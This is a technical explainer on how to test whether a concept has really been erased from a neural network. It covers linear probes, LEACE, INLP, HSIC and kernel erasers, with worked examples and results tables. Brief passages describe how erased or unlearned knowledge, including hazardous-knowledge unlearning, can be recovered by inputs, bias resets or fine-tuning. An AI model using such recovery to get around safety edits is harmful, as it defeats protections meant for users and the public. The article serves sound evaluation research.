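# How to verify that a concept has been erased from a neural network

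## Concept erasure, probes and the different meanings of "removed"

Concept erasure means editing a neural network, or the intermediate values it computes, so that nobody can read out a chosen concept and the network can no longer use it. The concept may be the gender of the person a text describes, an artist's style, a body of knowledge about pathogens, or the recognition that an input is a test. The function or weight edit meant to remove the concept is called the eraser. Whether an eraser has worked depends on what "removed" means, and researchers use the word for at least five different conditions.

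### Representations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, which are called activations. The vector of activations at a given layer and position is the input's representation there. Language models compute a separate vector for every word or word fragment at every layer. These vectors are long, and the representations used in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) contain 768 to 5,376 numbers. A single number in a vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

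In concept erasure, a concept is a label on each input, usually with two or a few possible values. A commonly used dataset consists of short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used it to erase gender from the representations of BERT, an early language model, while trying to keep profession readable. The label is narrower than the idea it stands for, so an eraser that relies on a two-valued gender label may leave in place aspects of gender that the two values don't capture.

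The usual way to find a concept in a representation is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept's label from the representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f_l(x) for the representation of input x at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a guess at the concept z. The tester runs labelled inputs through the model, records the representations, and trains g on some of them without changing the model. The tester then scores g on held-out examples, which were not used to fit the eraser or train the probe. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the representation's entries, plus a constant, with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also use curved boundaries and nonlinear combinations of entries.

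The simplest score is accuracy, but it is only meaningful when compared with a chance baseline, the best accuracy possible without looking at the representation. If 70 per cent of the biographies describe men, always answering "man" is right 70 per cent of the time, so a probe's accuracy of 72 per cent is barely better than chance. The same accuracy on an evenly split dataset would be substantial. Leakage is the amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds the chance baseline after erasure.

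Many studies prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random input with the concept higher than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the balance of labels. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a toy network in which each feature is present in one input out of ten on average. A predictor that always answers "absent" for a feature in this network has 90 per cent accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, so an output can shrink almost to zero without changing its AUROC if the inputs stay in the same order.

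### Kinds of eraser

Replacing every representation with zeros would erase the concept, but it would also erase everything else. Every practical eraser is therefore also designed to limit collateral damage, the loss of information or abilities other than the concept.

The oldest erasers are linear projections. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It begins by training a linear classifier, with weight vector w, to predict the concept. Such a classifier responds only to the part of x that lies along w, so INLP subtracts that part:

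x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

With w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the classifier now gives every input the same score. Other directions usually still carry some of the signal, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until linear classifiers do no better than always guessing the majority class. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, uses a formula instead of a loop. It computes how the representation covaries with the labels and removes just that part, moving the vectors as little as possible on average. A theorem guarantees that no linear classifier can then predict the labels better than a constant guess. The first large use of concept erasure was fairness, for instance keeping gender or race out of hiring and loan decisions. Interpretability researchers use the same tools to test what a model relies on. For example, they delete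 information about parts of speech from every layer and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

Nonlinear erasers are meant to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the concept. In adversarial methods, one network is trained to predict the concept while another alters the representation to prevent this. Kernel methods instead minimise a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept. Obliviator, introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the concept, drawn from a very rich family. With a suitable family, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent, but in practice it has to be estimated from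 a finite sample. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines an HSIC penalty with a reconstruction test, in which a decoder has to rebuild the original representation from the erased one and the concept label. This discourages the eraser from removing other information.

Gradient methods use the gradients of a neural probe to change representations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) moves each representation toward the probe's decision boundary, where the probe can't distinguish the classes, then trains another probe and repeats. MANCE is similar but only moves representations in directions along which nearby natural representations already vary. These methods have mostly the same applications as the linear methods, usually removing gender or race.

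Other erasers change a trained model's weights. Language-model researchers often use "unlearning" broadly, for any such change meant to stop the model from showing chosen knowledge or abilities. Privacy law was an early motive. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on that data too, a reading that lawyers still debate.

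Another motive for erasure was to stop models from revealing hazardous knowledge, since users can talk a model out of its trained refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, along with an unlearning method whose later version is called RMU. The method minimises L = L_forget + α·L_retain. The forget loss pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original values. The first version took the direction of this push from the difference between the model's activations when prompted as a novice and when prompted as an expert. RMU uses a random direction instead, according to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). The retain loss penalises changes to the activations on ordinary text, and α sets its weight.

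Image generators are trained on web collections too large to filter thoroughly, so they can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content. *VisualErase* (2026) lists these risks as reasons for erasure. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, a fine-tuning method that needs only the concept's name. ESD trains a copy of the model to steer away from what the original would have generated for that name. Some later methods change only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the image.

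### Why an eraser's own score is weak evidence

Each of these methods lowers a particular number. INLP stops when its own linear classifiers fail, Obliviator minimises an estimate of HSIC, and RMU lowers a loss on activations. A good final value shows that the optimisation worked, but we would expect the same value if the concept had survived in a form that the number does not measure.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) criticizes unlearning benchmarks that count failed answers, because methods that block answers "optimize exactly what the benchmark counts" and a model that refuses everything can score very well. MANCE addresses a related problem by training a new probe from scratch every eight rounds. Once an edit has removed the easiest signal, a new probe can find what the old one missed.

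Some erasure methods have later turned out to leave the concept recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues recount how researchers in 2016 took the direction from "she" to "he" out of word vectors, and how others showed three years later that this had hidden the gender information without removing it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* presented ESD's edits as permanent and secure even against a user who has the model's weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) then found input vectors that brought erased concepts back for several methods, including ESD. For nonlinear erasers in general, Simai and colleagues write that existing guarantees leave it uncertain whether an attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". Testing whether a concept is gone therefore requires data and probes that the eraser was not trained against.

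### Five questions behind one word

In the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, whether a feature counted as removed depended on how it was tested and which parts of the network the tester could change. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and the researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. When training could change only the output stage, B's output no longer indicated B, with an average AUROC of 0.505 over 100 networks (0.5 is chance). Yet resetting the output's bias, a single number, to its earlier value brought AUROC back to 0.815. When training could change the compression stage equally fast, resetting the bias no longer worked, and a linear probe's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect information about B after this kind of weakening.

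A linear probe evaluated on held-out data tests whether a linear model can find the concept in a layer. This matters in practice because the last layer of a typical classifier is itself linear. Ravfogel and colleagues reasoned that if no linear model can find gender in the input to that layer, the layer cannot use gender.

In one sense, a concept has been removed only if no probe of any kind can recover it, which means that the representation and the concept are statistically independent. Testers check this by training several kinds of nonlinear probes, but they can try only some of the possible ones. A successful probe shows that the concept has not been removed in this sense, but a failed one does not prove that it has, as Samanta and colleagues stress.

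Later layers may be able to rebuild a concept that was erased at an earlier layer. If the erased representation were independent of the concept, nothing computed from it alone could recover the concept. But a language model's later layers also use the vectors at other positions, which the eraser may not have changed. These layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover a concept that linear probes can't detect. The test is to apply the eraser at one layer, run the rest of the network, and probe the later layers.

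Finding out whether a concept still affects a network's outputs requires a behavioural test, which examines what the model produces, such as answers to questions, generated images, or differences in its decisions between groups. Probes cannot replace this test. Belinkov points out that a probe shows a correlation between representation and label, and a network may carry information that it doesn't use in its predictions. Behavioural tests can also miss a concept that the network retains. Lu and colleagues distinguish image generators that avoid a concept they could still draw from generators that have lost the ability to draw it, and the two can produce similar images on an ordinary prompt.

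"Removed" can also mean that the weights no longer hold the concept. An eraser that edits only activations leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off gets the concept back. The usual test for weight edits is fine-tuning recovery, which means training the edited model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns. Privacy research sets a stricter standard, which is to match a model retrained from scratch without the data in question. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match such a model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call matching it "true forgetting", as opposed to suppressing behaviour or weakening a representation. Even retraining doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce the concept. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator trained without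 any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, which might still draw something that looks like him.

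## Linear guardedness and the held-out linear probe

One of these conditions is that no linear model can detect the concept in a layer. This condition has an exact mathematical definition. Belrose and colleagues call it linear guardedness, and they designed their LEACE method to achieve it.

Let E be the representation of a randomly chosen input and Z the input's concept label. E linearly guards Z if, for every nonnegative convex loss function, no affine predictor b + WE, with weights W and constant b, has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss function compares a prediction with the label and gives lower values to better predictions. It is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

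This definition covers the common linear probes, because logistic regression, least-squares regression and linear support vector machines all minimise convex losses. It also suggests a way to measure partial erasure. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores how strongly a representation encodes a concept by subtracting the loss of a fitted probe from the loss of the best constant predictor. Under linear guardedness, this difference is zero for the best affine probe under any convex loss.

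### Equal class means

Nobody could check every convex loss one by one. Belrose and colleagues proved that it is enough to compare averages: E linearly guards Z if and only if the mean representation is the same in every class. For a concept with two values, write μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean representations with and without the concept, and p for the share of inputs that have it. Then

Cov(E, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

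so equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between the label and every entry of the representation.

One half of the proof starts from equal means. Take any affine predictor and look at the inputs in class z. Because the loss L is convex, the average loss over these inputs is at least the loss of their average prediction (this is Jensen's inequality):

average of L(b + WE, z) over class z ≥ L(b + Wμ, z)

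Here μ is the mean that all classes share. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + Wμ for every input. Averaging over the classes shows that every affine predictor has a loss at least as high as that of some constant predictor.

The other half starts from guardedness and uses only one loss, the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. The best constant prediction is the probability p for every input, with all weights at zero. At that point the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(E, Z). If any entry were not zero, a small change in the corresponding weight would reduce the loss below that of the best constant, which guardedness rules out. So the covariance is zero and the class means are equal. The published proof extends this to any number of classes.

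### The LEACE formula

LEACE makes the class means equal with a single formula:

r(E) = E − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (E − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation's entries, and μ is the overall mean. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the data. Multiplying by Σ^{−1/2} whitens them, which means rescaling and mixing the entries until each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. P is an orthogonal projection that keeps only the part of the whitened vector lying along Σ^{−1/2} Cov(E, Z), the direction in which the class means differ. Multiplying by Σ^{1/2} undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

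LEACE removes one dimension for a two-valued concept and at most k − 1 for k classes, far fewer than INLP removes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech classes from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, after which a classifier could still beat the majority baseline.

Whitening keeps the edit small, as a two-dimensional example from the same paper shows. Let x₁ and Z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + Z. The class means are then (0, 1) and (0, −1). Setting x₂ to zero makes them equal, but moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. Since x₁ is independent of Z but predicts part of x₂, LEACE keeps that part and replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁, x₁). This also makes the class means equal, and the mean squared distance is 1, the smallest possible for an affine eraser that equalises the means.

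The example also shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. The best linear classifier here computes x₂ − x₁, which equals Z. Projecting out that direction turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + Z/2, x₁ + Z/2), and the class means still differ. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured this effect in BERT. After they projected out the weight directions of a logistic regression for gender, a new linear probe still identified gender with 98.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.1 per cent before.

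### Why a probe on the eraser's own data is no evidence

LEACE estimates the means and covariances from a fitting sample because the true values are unknown. After erasure, the class means in that sample are equal up to rounding. The theorem applies to finite datasets as well as whole populations, so no affine predictor can beat a constant on the sample. A logistic regression trained to its optimum on the sample gives every input the same score, so by construction its AUROC there is 0.5 and its accuracy equals the majority baseline.

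He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this check the probe-to-chance audit in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They ran it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Across 85 pairs of attributes, four image encoders and five splits of the data, the probe's AUROC after LEACE was exactly 0.5 every time. The audit can reveal a bug in the eraser's code but not leakage on new data, because the score would be the same however much leakage there was.

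Scoring the probe on new inputs doesn't fix the test if the probe was trained on the same data used to fit the eraser. Such a probe gives the same output for every input, so it scores at chance on any dataset. Naowarat and colleagues point out that earlier work on concept erasure, including the original LEACE evaluation, often trained probes this way.

Fitting the eraser on all the data and then splitting them into training and test sets for the probe causes a different problem. The eraser makes the class means equal over all the data. If the two sets have the same class proportions, any difference between the means in the training set must come with an opposite difference in the test set. A linear probe can then learn the wrong sign and score below chance. Naowarat and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting the eraser, training the probe and scoring the probe on three separate sets.

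### What held-out data reveal

With this three-way split, LEACE no longer appears to erase concepts perfectly. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes that Naowarat and colleagues trained on BERT and on HuBERT, a speech model. Leakage is in percentage points.

| Concept and model | Before erasure | After LEACE | Majority baseline | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% | 5.1 |
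| Gender, BERT fine-tuned to predict professions | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 15.0 |
| Speech sounds, HuBERT | 87.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% | 21.8 |
| Speaker identity, HuBERT | 79.9% | 54.4% | 2.7% | 51.7 |

The first row uses the same biographies on which Belrose and colleagues reported chance accuracy for gender in 2023. Most of the linear signal is gone in that row, but some remains. In the last row, most of it remains.

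The speech results reflect a change of population as well as estimation error, because the eraser was fitted on 40 speakers and the probe on 40 others. Fitting LEACE on the probe's training data instead lowered the probe's accuracy at identifying speakers to 2.7 per cent, which is the baseline. Fitting it on 1,172 other speakers, while still removing 40 dimensions, lowered accuracy only to 39.7 per cent. An eraser for a concept with an open-ended list of values, such as a person's identity, has to work on values missing from its training data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

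Even without a change of population, some leakage remains because the eraser has to estimate the class means. He and colleagues derive its approximate size in whitened coordinates. Let δ be the true difference between the two class means. From n examples, the eraser obtains an estimate δ + ξ, where each entry of the error ξ has a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)). It then removes the direction of the estimate. What survives of δ is, apart from its sign, the part of ξ at right angles to that direction. For a representation with d entries, the squared length of this residual is about

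(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

The residual is therefore of order d/n. It doesn't depend on how strongly the model encoded the concept, provided that the original signal was large compared with the error. If both classes follow a bell-shaped distribution, the best possible linear score on new data has an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For a representation with 768 entries and a concept present in half of the inputs, 10,000 fitting examples give a residual with a squared length of 0.31 and an AUROC of up to 0.65. With 100,000 examples, these values fall to 0.031 and 0.55, and with a million, the AUROC can reach only about 0.52. Rare concepts are harder to erase. If only 5 per cent of 100,000 examples have the concept, the AUROC limit rises from 0.55 to 0.61.

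These are rough upper limits, since a real probe has to estimate the residual's direction from its own data, but they are close to the CelebA results. Each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 images, for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.56 if a quarter of the images have the attribute. The held-out linear probes of He and colleagues had average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. We should therefore expect probes to score slightly above chance on new data even when a LEACE eraser is correctly fitted. An AUROC far above the formula's value would suggest another cause, such as a change of population.

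### Equal means do not imply chance accuracy

The theorem is also limited to convex losses, and more data cannot change this. Accuracy corresponds to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer. This loss is not convex because it jumps at the decision boundary.

Suppose the representation is a single number, h, and the classes Z = 0 and Z = 1 are equally frequent. When Z = 0, h is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When Z = 1, h is always 0. The mean of h is 0 in both classes, so Cov(h, Z) = 0 and h linearly guards Z. LEACE therefore leaves h unchanged, and logistic regression predicts a probability of one half for every input.

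Consider a linear classifier that answers Z = 0 if h is above 0.5 and Z = 1 otherwise. It is right when h = 1 or h = 0 and wrong when h = −1. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, compared with a chance baseline of 50 per cent. A nonlinear classifier that applies the same threshold to |h| is always right.

Logistic regression does not find the 75 per cent rule because its loss depends on how far each input lies from the threshold. Three quarters of the inputs are on the correct side at a distance of 0.5, and one quarter are on the wrong side at a distance of 1.5. Because 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.25 × 1.5, the reduction in loss on the correct inputs cannot outweigh the increase on the wrong ones. Using h − 0.5 as the score for Z = 0 would give an average cross-entropy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for always predicting a probability of one half.

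The gap can be much larger. Suppose h is still 0 when Z = 1, but when Z = 0 it is +1 in 98 per cent of cases and −49 in the other 2 per cent. The means are still equal because the rare extreme values cancel the common ones, but the threshold at 0.5 has an accuracy of 99 per cent, and h has an AUROC of 0.98 as a score for Z = 0. He and colleagues make the general point that equal means don't make every linear score uninformative under AUROC. A logistic regression fitted to its optimum would still return a constant here, even on fresh data. Limiting h to the range from −1 to 1 before fitting the probe would expose the difference, so it is worth checking a representation for extreme values before trusting a probe that finds nothing.

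A similar gap appears when guardedness is only approximate. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measure leakage as the reduction in cross-entropy that a linear model achieves over the best constant prediction. They note that a model can be perfectly accurate even when this reduction is small. For example, a probe on balanced data that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 is never wrong, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the constant prediction's 0.693. They therefore define a separate condition based on accuracy, which requires the best linear classifier to beat the best constant prediction by less than a chosen margin. Reporting only the loss can miss this kind of leakage, so it is better to report accuracy or AUROC as well.

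### What a linear probe at chance establishes

Suppose a properly run test uses separate data for the eraser, the probe and the final score, and the probe's accuracy is no better than the baseline. This supports the fairly narrow claim that a linear probe trained with this loss, on about this many examples, cannot predict the label from this layer's representation of inputs from this population. It does not establish linear guardedness for the population, as He and colleagues note, because the result comes from only one fitted probe.

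A probe may score near chance because it had too little data. In the example with 768 entries and 100,000 fitting examples, the best linear score had an AUROC of 0.55. Under the same assumptions, a probe trained on 10,000 examples would reach only about 0.515. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.018, so the tester could not distinguish this result from chance. The report of any test therefore needs the sizes of the probe's training and test sets and an uncertainty interval.

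The results should also include the probe's accuracy before erasure. Naowarat and colleagues warn that low leakage means little if a probe could hardly find the concept in the original representation. For gender in BERT, the probe was 99.1 per cent accurate before erasure, so it can detect the concept when it is present.

The result also applies only to the model as it was when the tester ran the probe. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes how further training of an encoder, the network that produces the representations, can move private information into directions that a previously fitted LEACE eraser doesn't touch. The paper's method refits the eraser every five epochs (passes through the training data). After further training, a tester has to run the probe again, and may have to refit the eraser first.

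Within these limits, there is a good case for starting with a linear probe, because many concepts seem to be encoded linearly. Naowarat and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent distinctions such as past and present tense as directions, and concepts with several values, such as part of speech, in low-dimensional subspaces. Belrose and colleagues argue from similar findings that successful erasure in deep networks may not need fundamentally nonlinear methods.

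The test also takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. Logistic regression has no local minima in which training can get stuck, and with a small penalty on large weights it has a single best solution. Two testers who use the same data and settings should therefore get the same result whatever their random starting points, whereas a neural probe's result can depend on the starting point. If a held-out linear probe clearly beats chance, the concept is still readable, and the tester can reject the claim of erasure without trying a stronger probe.

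A concept may still be recoverable when a linear probe fails to find it. On the CelebA representations where linear probes scored close to chance after LEACE, small neural networks still had average AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903. A probe of the whole population can also miss information that remains within groups, such as people in the same profession or patients with the same diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a later classifier with more than two output classes can sometimes recover a concept that no linear model finds directly.

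Linear encoding is an empirical tendency with known exceptions. Naowarat and colleagues cite recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Erasure during training could encourage such exceptions. Belrose and colleagues suggested building their eraser into training, but left open whether the network would then learn to represent the protected attribute entirely nonlinearly. If it did, a linear probe could stay at chance throughout training while the network continued to use the concept.

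## Nonlinear probes and statistical independence

Linear guardedness requires only that the classes have equal means. Classes with equal means can still differ in their variances or in the correlations between entries, and a nonlinear probe can use any such difference. A representation is nonlinearly guarded against a family of nonlinear predictors if no predictor in that family beats chance. The family has to be specified because a small neural network may beat chance even when no quadratic function does.

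### Information available to a class of predictors

Let V be a class of predictors that includes all the constant ones. V-information measures how much the predictors in V gain from the representation E when they predict the concept Z:

I_V(E → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | E)

Here H_V(Z) is the lowest expected cross-entropy of any constant prediction, and H_V(Z | E) is the lowest that a predictor in V can reach using E. A difference of zero between them means that E guards Z against V under this loss. Pont and Garth's concept score estimates this difference when the probe is a logistic regression.

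Adding predictors to V can raise V-information but never lower it. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals the mutual information I(E; Z). This is zero exactly when E and Z are statistically independent, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every class.

V-information can depend heavily on the choice of V. Suppose three entries of a representation, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each +1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally likely, and the concept is present when their product is +1. Within each class, any two entries are still independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the averages of single entries and of products of two entries are the same in both classes. By the theorem on equal class means, applied to a vector containing the entries and these products, no quadratic predictor can do better than a constant under a convex loss. A cubic predictor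 can multiply the three entries and always be right. The V-information is therefore 0 bits for quadratic predictors and 1 bit for cubic ones. With more entries, the same construction prevents polynomials of any chosen degree from doing better than a constant.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can also increase when we transform the representation E, because the transformation may carry out a computation that no predictor in V can perform. A probe for Z can therefore fail on E and succeed on a transformed version of it, although the transformation added no information about Z.

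### The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion

Nobody can try every predictor, but kernel methods can compare whole distributions. A feature map φ turns each representation into a longer, possibly infinite vector whose entries are functions of the original entries. The kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) gives the dot product of two such vectors without constructing them. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 when the distance between x and x′ is much smaller than the bandwidth σ and close to 0 when it is much larger.

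HSIC sums the squared covariances between these features and those of the concept. For a concept with two values, and a label kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 for different ones,

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² ‖m₁ − m₀‖²

where p is again the share of inputs with the concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean feature vectors of the two classes. This follows from the covariance formula for linear guardedness, with φ(E) in place of E. If φ leaves the representation unchanged, HSIC is zero exactly when E linearly guards Z.

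A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean feature vectors. When HSIC is zero under a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel, the classes have the same mean feature vector, so they have the same distribution and the representation is independent of the concept. The quadratic kernel (x·x′ + 1)² is not characteristic. Its features include only single entries and products of two entries, so its HSIC is zero in the three-entry example.

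The true value of HSIC depends on the whole population. Akbari and colleagues give the standard estimator for n examples:

HSICₙ = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between representations, and L is the corresponding matrix for labels. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, centres K and L by removing their row and column averages. The trace sums the products of their corresponding centred entries, so the estimate is large when inputs with similar representations tend to have the same label.

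Suppose four inputs are each represented by one number. The two inputs with the concept are at 0, and the two without it are at d. If s is the value of the Gaussian kernel between 0 and d, then after centring, every entry of K is ±(1 − s)/2 and every entry of L is ±1/2, with matching signs. The sixteen products add up to 4(1 − s), so the estimate is (1 − s)/4. With a bandwidth of 1, the estimate is 0.098 for d = 1 and only 0.0012 for d = 0.1, even though a threshold between the two points classifies every input correctly in both cases.

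A small HSIC may therefore just mean that the classes are close together relative to the bandwidth. Simai and colleagues prove more generally that shrinking a representation towards zero drives its Gaussian HSIC to zero but leaves its mutual information with the concept unchanged, because the scaling is reversible. To prevent their eraser from lowering HSIC this way, they rescale every vector to the same length before computing it, and they set the bandwidth from the median distance in each batch. This prevents overall shrinkage, but a concept that moves the vectors only slightly, compared with their other variation, will still contribute little to HSIC.

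In finite samples, the estimator has a positive bias of order 1/n, so it is usually above zero even for independent data, and its raw value means little without a reference. A permutation test provides one by shuffling the labels many times, recomputing the estimate each time, and checking whether the estimate from the original labels is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. Simai and colleagues include such a test among their checks.

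The other problem is that a complex enough function can fit the labels of any finite sample, even labels that are independent of the representation. Akbari and colleagues explain that HSIC avoids this by favouring smooth functions, which in effect assumes that any real dependence is smooth. If the concept instead alternates between present and absent in a hundred narrow strips along one direction, the true HSIC is above zero, but with a wide bandwidth it may be smaller than the sampling noise. A permutation test that finds nothing is therefore evidence only against dependence strong and smooth enough to detect at that sample size and bandwidth, and does not prove independence.

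### Protection against one kernel fails against another

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether there is a single feature space in which an eraser can remove a concept completely. Their eraser chooses one direction to remove from a kernel's feature space, while an adversary trains a linear classifier on what remains. A neural network then learns to turn the edited features back into ordinary vectors. They applied this to GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, with each word labelled male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel identified the label with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

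The table shows the average accuracy after erasure, where chance is about 50 per cent. The polynomial probe's settings always differ from the eraser's. The neural network has one hidden layer.

| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe | Neural network | Sigmoid probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% | 49% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% | 49% |
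| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% | 49% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% | 49% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% | 49% |

Linear erasure lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 54 per cent, but a polynomial probe still reached 98 per cent. (The paper's introduction reports over 99 per cent for kernel classifiers, but the highest value in its results is 98.) Erasing with a nonlinear kernel gave some protection against probes using the same kernel, but almost none against the polynomial probe or the neural network probe. Even a polynomial eraser failed against a polynomial probe with different settings. Combining several kernels did not help either.

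An eraser that works with one kernel can fail against a probe with another because it removes a direction in its own kernel's feature space, while the probe uses different features. For vectors with two entries, the kernel (x·x′)² has the features x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂². These don't include x₁ or x₂, so an edit in this space won't necessarily stop a linear probe. Adding a positive constant to x·x′ before squaring adds x₁ and x₂, up to scale, but no cubic products. Changing a polynomial kernel's settings also changes its features, which is why polynomial probes could get around a polynomial eraser.

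The Gaussian kernel result is consistent with the theorem that equal mean feature vectors imply independence, because the theorem applies to the features φ(x) of actual representations. The eraser edits feature vectors, and an edited feature vector usually isn't the image under φ of any ordinary vector, so the network that converts it back can only approximate it. Ravfogel and colleagues also approximated the infinite feature space with 1,024 features. A Gaussian probe with the same settings still reached 69 per cent on average, so the mean feature vectors clearly differed.

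Akbari and colleagues add that equalising the class means of edited features stops only linear predictors from recovering the concept from those features. A nonlinear predictor may still recover it.

### Erasers that aim at independence

More recent methods try to match whole distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection onto a chosen number of dimensions. The projection minimises ‖m₁ − m₀‖², the squared distance between mean feature vectors in the HSIC formula. This distance, before squaring, is the maximum mean discrepancy. LEOPARD sums five Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths to detect differences at several scales. It did not fully remove strong linear signals by itself, and it worked better when LEACE removed them first.

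With that first step, reducing BERT's representations of biographies from 768 to 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy from 99.4 to 54.1 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent baseline. Profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0 to 54.1 per cent. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9 per cent for gender and 65.5 per cent for profession. The method did less well on tweets labelled by dialect as a proxy for race, where probes were still 57.2 per cent accurate on balanced data with only 15 dimensions left. A projection cannot reshape the dimensions it keeps, so erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept may require discarding many dimensions.

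Obliviator can reshape the representation because it trains a series of small neural networks. Each network lowers the estimated HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping HSIC with the original representation high. Between networks, Obliviator computes new features that covary strongly with the information to be kept and have no measured covariance with the concept. Akbari and colleagues tested the result with three runs of a neural probe and seven settings of a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, and reported the highest accuracy among them. On three datasets, this accuracy was close to the majority baseline for Obliviator and 8 to 14 percentage points above it for the best competing method.

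Simai and colleagues offer a theorem in place of a purely empirical argument. It assumes that a representation E is a function f(U, Z) of the concept Z and some other content U, that different pairs (U, Z) always give different representations, and that U and Z are independent. Write R for the erased representation, and suppose that R is independent of Z and that the method's decoder rebuilds E perfectly from R and Z. Then, for discrete variables,

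I(E; R) = I(Z; R) + I(E; R | Z) = H(E | Z) − H(E | R, Z) = H(U)

The first equality holds because R is computed from E alone. Independence makes I(Z; R) zero, and perfect reconstruction makes H(E | R, Z) zero. The remaining term, H(E | Z), equals H(U) by the assumptions about f and U. So R keeps all the information in U.

This result is useful for understanding collateral damage, but it doesn't help verify erasure because it assumes that R and Z are independent. The paper also does not claim that training achieves perfect reconstruction or independence. On BERT representations of biographies, when probe accuracy for gender was about 56 per cent, the method preserved about 74 per cent accuracy for profession, compared with at most 61 per cent for Obliviator. At the corresponding point for representations from a LLaMA model, gender accuracy was about 63 per cent, some 9 points above the baseline.

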